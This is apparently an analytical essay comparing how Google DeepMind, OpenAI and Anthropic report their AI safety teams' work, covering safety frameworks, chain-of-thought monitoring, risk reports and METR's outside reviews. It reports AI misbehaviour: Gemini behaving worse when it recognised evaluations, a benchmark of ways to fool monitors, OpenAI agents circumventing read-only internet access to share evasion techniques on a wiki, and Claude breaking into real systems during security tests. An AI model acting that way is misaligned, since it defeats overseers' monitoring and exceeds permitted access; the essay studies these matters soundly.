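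One commenter on the Alignment Forum liked what the paper proposed but thought that Google DeepMind already had enough good plans, and that safety was held back by whether its leaders would agree to "moderately costly things". The commenter believed the same was true of Anthropic. If so, a team summary omits what outsiders most need to know, since researchers are unlikely to announce that their employer has refused to do such things. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that the team has "significant leadership support", as one would expect in a job advertisement. The summary they published alongside it provides better evidence, reporting that Google put probes into its products even though this meant a complicated change to many parts of its systems.

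### The safety framework and Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Shah and Farquhar, version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework made it much clearer which precautions for security and model release should follow at each critical capability level. It also contained a section on misalignment, which they say was a first for any company. Version 3 added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which cover less severe risks and carry lighter obligations. Work that the team had mostly done itself in 2024 now involved many teams across Google.

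In the 2024 post, the team also took pride in "currently setting the bar on transparency" about dangerous capability evaluations and about how the company was carrying out its framework, and hoped other labs would follow. That claim may have been fair at the time. Seven months later, on 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called this one of the most irresponsible releases in recent memory and pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published such reports with their models.

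According to a later account in TIME, a Google product head, Tulsee Doshi, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google published detailed results in a 17-page document, concluding that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.

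Google wrote in that document that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them. It eventually told TIME that they included three private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute received the model only after Google had released it.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed the open letter that Nolan also reported. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, the group behind the letter, lists the pledges at issue, which Google made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They included assessing a model's risks before deploying it and explaining governments' role in the assessment. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception".

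One LessWrong user defended Google, arguing that the company had promised to report on its models but had not said when, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. Others replied that people naturally expect a safety report by the time they can use the product. The defender eventually conceded that Google had not fully complied. OpenAI had also published late, taking 22 days to produce a report on its Deep Research tool that February.

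If Doshi was right, Google had test results when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose not to publish them. The team's standard in 2024 had been whether the work was actually done, but for almost five weeks after the release, outsiders had only the company's word that it had been. Shah and Farquhar do not repeat the claim about transparency or mention the episode, though they point readers to the company's published risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

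### Working on current models

Some of the team's main work in 2026 hardly appears in the 2024 post. Shah and Farquhar say the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the ones future systems would pose. Its Deep Alignment area now looks for ways to align today's Gemini models that should also work on later ones, and works with the Gemini teams to apply them. The team thinks today's models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research, and that those may arrive soon.

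Farquhar and Shah admit that focusing on future systems has probably made them late to some useful work on current ones. They still present this focus as one of the team's distinctive strengths, and they expect that much of the work on current systems will not carry over to the dangerous ones. The two posts, published in the same month, are hard to reconcile unless the team can tell which work on current models will last, and neither post explains how to tell.

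Putting research into practice is slow. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy hundreds of competing requirements, and changing one thing can unpredictably disrupt others. The team therefore needed more software engineering relative to machine learning research.

Current models have also become harder to test. The team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the exercise as a test of strategic skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved better when it recognised one. A tester who knows only that a model noticed the test therefore cannot tell whether its real behaviour is better or worse than the result. Partly for this reason, the team now builds some tests from real uses of its models and adds an opportunity for sabotage. The team expects these tests to miss very competent schemers but hopes to catch early ones.

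### Did the team change minds about chain of thought?

The boldest claim in the new summary is about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar have the impression that their work "meaningfully moved the field". They say that many researchers used to dismiss chain of thought because it often does not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that the industry now tentatively agrees that it is very useful and worth preserving.

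The team argued that a model's written reasoning is most often misleading on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without it. When a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing, the text must contain information the model needs. Many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would require such written reasoning, so a monitor reading it would have evidence to detect. The team supported the argument with experiments and devised a measure of how far it still applies to new model designs. It also built an automatic check on whether people can understand the reasoning, since necessary information could still be unreadable.

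The sceptical view that the team says it helped to overturn did exist, though Mowshowitz held only half of it. In his review of the strategy paper, he objected that researchers had shown that the reasoning of two recent models was often unfaithful, but he also thought it was a good idea to try to keep reasoning readable.

It is harder to establish that this team changed people's minds. It made its argument in a position paper written with various other organisations, which is good evidence that the view was widely shared but makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom. Models were also getting better at long written reasoning, and some researchers may have changed their minds just from reading it. A statement from a rival lab that it had kept its models' reasoning readable because of this research would be much stronger evidence of the team's influence. Shah and Farquhar themselves call their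 claim an impression.

### Growth figures and plans

The 2026 summary contains no figures for the team's growth, which the 2024 post had featured prominently. According to Wiblin's notes on his interview with Shah, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the end of 2025. The team may still have grown, but outsiders can no longer work out by how much. A new percentage would also have been hard to interpret, because so much of the frontier safety work had moved to other teams.

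The summary has no section on future plans either; that section is in the hiring post, under the same heading as in 2024. There, Farquhar and Shah write that they expect to spend more of their effort putting research into practice, and to rely "in the near future" on system-level safeguards, including those in the team's AI Control Roadmap. They think they have already done much of the easier work on chain of thought, and plan to prepare for models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. They will also continue to work on amplified oversight, because alignment is the only approach they know of that might still work for very powerful systems.

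## How OpenAI and Anthropic report the work of their safety teams

The alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to publish regular summaries of their work like Google DeepMind's from 2024 and 2026. Both companies publish a lot about safety, but in smaller pieces or for other purposes. An outsider who wants to know which projects a team has dropped has to read dozens of separate posts and guess.

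### OpenAI's lab notebook

OpenAI launched its *Alignment Research Blog* in December 2025 with an introduction and two technical posts. The introduction, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas that are too rough, too narrow or changing too quickly to justify a paper. The researchers wanted to share work that would otherwise have stayed inside the company and to get feedback early enough to use it. They expected people from many teams to write for the blog.

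Naomi Bashkansky, who works on OpenAI's alignment team, gave a more personal reason for the blog in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* (2025). After joining the team that January, Bashkansky found more safety research than expected, but much of it had no suitable outlet. It was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers were not on LessWrong.

The introduction originally began by saying that OpenAI researches how to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that can build better versions of itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was dismayed that OpenAI seemed to take for granted that such a system could be built safely. He had assumed that one of a safety team's main responsibilities was to find out whether anyone could do so, and to argue strongly against building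 it if not.

An OpenAI safety researcher thanked Habryka and agreed that if the company could not do this safely, it should not do it at all. OpenAI then added the word "safely" to the sentence, with a footnote quoting an earlier company statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This is weaker than the researcher's reply because the footnote only covers deployment, and Habryka was worried about building such a system. A self-improving AI might do harm inside the company before anyone decided whether to release it.

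The researcher also tried to find the source of the disagreement. Habryka wanted to know whether any version of self-improvement would be safe. The researcher thought the best way to find out was to study one particular path to it and keep checking whether that path was on track. If attempts to fix problems kept failing, safety researchers could use the evidence to make the strongest possible case for stopping. The researcher accepted that this was riskier than settling the question in advance, but thought it more practical. It may be, but the method protects people only if the company's leaders listen to the case for stopping, and OpenAI did not explain in the post what evidence would persuade them.

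OpenAI had set out its safety principles nine months before the blog, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company explained that it used to picture AGI arriving in a sudden jump, which is why it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks releasing them helps safety because the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. OpenAI also wants to use several layers of defence, so that all of them would have to fail before anything went badly wrong, and to find safety methods that improve as models become more capable.

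Critics welcomed OpenAI's document but objected to its contents. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought it was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly rejected several of them. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, was glad that OpenAI had joined the public debate but objected to its strategy and to how it communicated that strategy.

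The document is of little use as a report on a safety team's work, because OpenAI could honour nearly all of its principles whether its safety team was large or tiny. OpenAI's claim that it openly shares safety insights and tries to "work in public" is easier to check. If Bashkansky was right about how much research had no outlet, the company was not yet doing this very well, and the blog was a sensible remedy.

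The blog has since covered a wider range of topics. In November 2026 it published a technical post on choosing which data to examine when testing a model's safety, and an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

A research blog may still leave out what the company's own models have been doing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reported that researchers had found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they had found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and techniques for evading their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after the discovery and said it was working out when and how to disclose such incidents. It has since published a framework for reporting misalignment,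 listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases*, together with six initial reports. These should be more useful to outsiders than another statement of principles, provided OpenAI also reports incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### Anthropic's blog and risk reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has a similar purpose to OpenAI's blog and a longer record. The company's alignment researchers use it to share notes and early findings that others might find useful but that they do not think merit a full publication. They posted 19 items in the first seven months of 2026.

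Several of these tested Anthropic's own methods. In January, researchers trained models to commit open sabotage and found that the company's usual audit before release could catch them. SLEIGHT-Bench, published in May, is a collection of records of AI behaviour designed to exploit the blind spots of the best monitoring systems. For another post, in April, researchers built AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents did better than human researchers.

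A company that publishes a list of ways to fool its monitors is being fairly open about the monitors' weaknesses. But none of the posts listed on the blog, which date from April 2022 to July 2026, looks back over the team's work to show which lines of research were unsuccessful. The papers behind Google DeepMind's 2024 summary have the same limitation. The closest thing to a statement of the team's priorities is probably a January 2025 post recommending problems on which it would like to see progress.

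Anthropic does look back in its risk reports, though more at its models and precautions than at its research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two reviews accompanied it, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

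The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and four ways they might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk that they would help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons the same. It rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. For new kinds of these weapons, made by better-funded groups, its rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

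The argument about sabotage shows how such a report works. Anthropic first said that its experience with earlier models and the way it had trained this one gave it little reason to expect hidden, dangerous goals, and that its tests had not found any. The model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests, so Anthropic next argued that the model was not capable of undermining them. It added that the model had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to carry out long tasks reliably. The company turned to its monitoring and security only after making these points, and then went through eight specific ways a disaster could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

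Setting out an argument this way is useful because a critic can attack any step. The report's final judgement is much harder to dispute. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because building advanced models kept it in a position to do various beneficial things. That conclusion depends on how much good Anthropic expects to do, and a company is not the best judge of its own usefulness.

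It is also unclear what would follow from a bad result. Anthropic publishes the reports under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Frontier Safety Framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a dispute over this version. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Shah had defended Google DeepMind's reluctance to make commitments in much the same way.

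### What METR could see

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also reviewed a separate report on sabotage by the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but thought some of the supporting claims were weak. It had seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

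Anthropic published its next report in August, and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The change counts in the reports' favour, since a company that only wanted to reassure readers would have left the rating alone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlighted another awkward disclosure in the 186-page report. For eleven months, Anthropic had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to stop people using the models to make weapons. The February rating for known weapons had therefore been too favourable.

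In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its argument on eight main claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also included a review by Claude, its own AI, of the assessment.

METR's human reviewers were less satisfied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have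 detected a higher risk if there had been one.

This last criticism matters more than any dispute over the rating. If a company would probably have reached a rating of "low" whether or not its models were dangerous, outsiders learn very little from it. An argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited also gets weaker with every new model, as Google DeepMind's team had warned in its strategy paper.

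Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but none of its conclusions. If Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned of METR's doubts.

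The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese-language report *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* (2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over what METR publishes about risk. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

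METR's better access did not necessarily give the public more evidence, because Anthropic could still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. This is a reasonable compromise if the evidence would speed up competitors, but outsiders must trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

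Outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewers reach any conclusions. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. While collecting records to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

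### A company website or a public forum?

When OpenAI launched its blog, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that Google DeepMind might want something similar. Google DeepMind's safety researchers already had a blog on Medium, but the commenter thought it was aimed at laypeople and mostly announced finished papers.

A Google DeepMind researcher replied that the team usually posted informal work straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and doubted that a separate website would help readers much. The researcher thought such a site mainly attaches the company's brand to a post, which improves the company's reputation and can bring the post more attention. The researcher called this a "symmetric weapon", because a famous name helps bad research as much as good, and considered it a drawback for informal work. The commenter was persuaded and withdrew the suggestion. Someone else asked OpenAI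 to copy its posts to LessWrong, and Bashkansky agreed.

The researcher was right about work intended for specialists. Habryka's objection led to a correction in the LessWrong discussion, and Google DeepMind's team had answered questions about its size and debate experiments in the same way. But a company's name can also be useful to readers, because a company finds it harder to distance itself from something on its own website. The team's 2023 slides, by contrast, carried a disclaimer that DeepMind had not endorsed them.

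By July 2026 the team was using both, publishing its own Substack newsletter and still cross-posting to the forum. Shah and Dragan have also argued for keeping AI reasoning readable, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a company site about the effects of AGI on society. The wider reach helps there because they are trying to persuade people who don't read the Alignment Forum.

The table below applies the six questions for judging a team summary to the main documents from the three companies. Anthropic's risk report contains little about the team, but this is not a fault because a risk report has a different purpose from a team summary.

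| Question | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | OpenAI's blog | Anthropic's blog | Anthropic's February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work, and how many? | Leaders, groups and growth rates; team size only in the comments | Research areas, but no growth figures | People from across the company; no total in the introduction | The Alignment Science team; no total on the main page | Covers the whole company, not one team |
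| Why these priorities? | Reasons for three "big bets" | Reasons for each area, plus the 2025 strategy | General aims; principles are on another page | Mostly post by post | Reasons for focusing on each threat |
| What failed? | Several projects and some debate results | Little about failed projects | No overall account in the introduction | Faults in models and monitors; no review of abandoned work | Limits of tests and safeguards |
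| What comes next? | A revised strategy and further debate experiments | Mostly in the separate hiring post | No specific plans in the introduction | No overall plan | Plans for each threat, and a separate roadmap |
| What is it withholding? | Little detail; a team member mentioned unpublished practical work in the comments | Most work on safeguards, and recent debate experiments | No general statement in the introduction | No general statement on the main page | Marked redactions, including a whole appendix |
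| Who can check it? | Forum readers, and users of Gemma Scope | Forum readers, and users of Gemma Scope 2 | Readers, including on LessWrong | Anyone using its released tests and tools | METR, using some non-public material |
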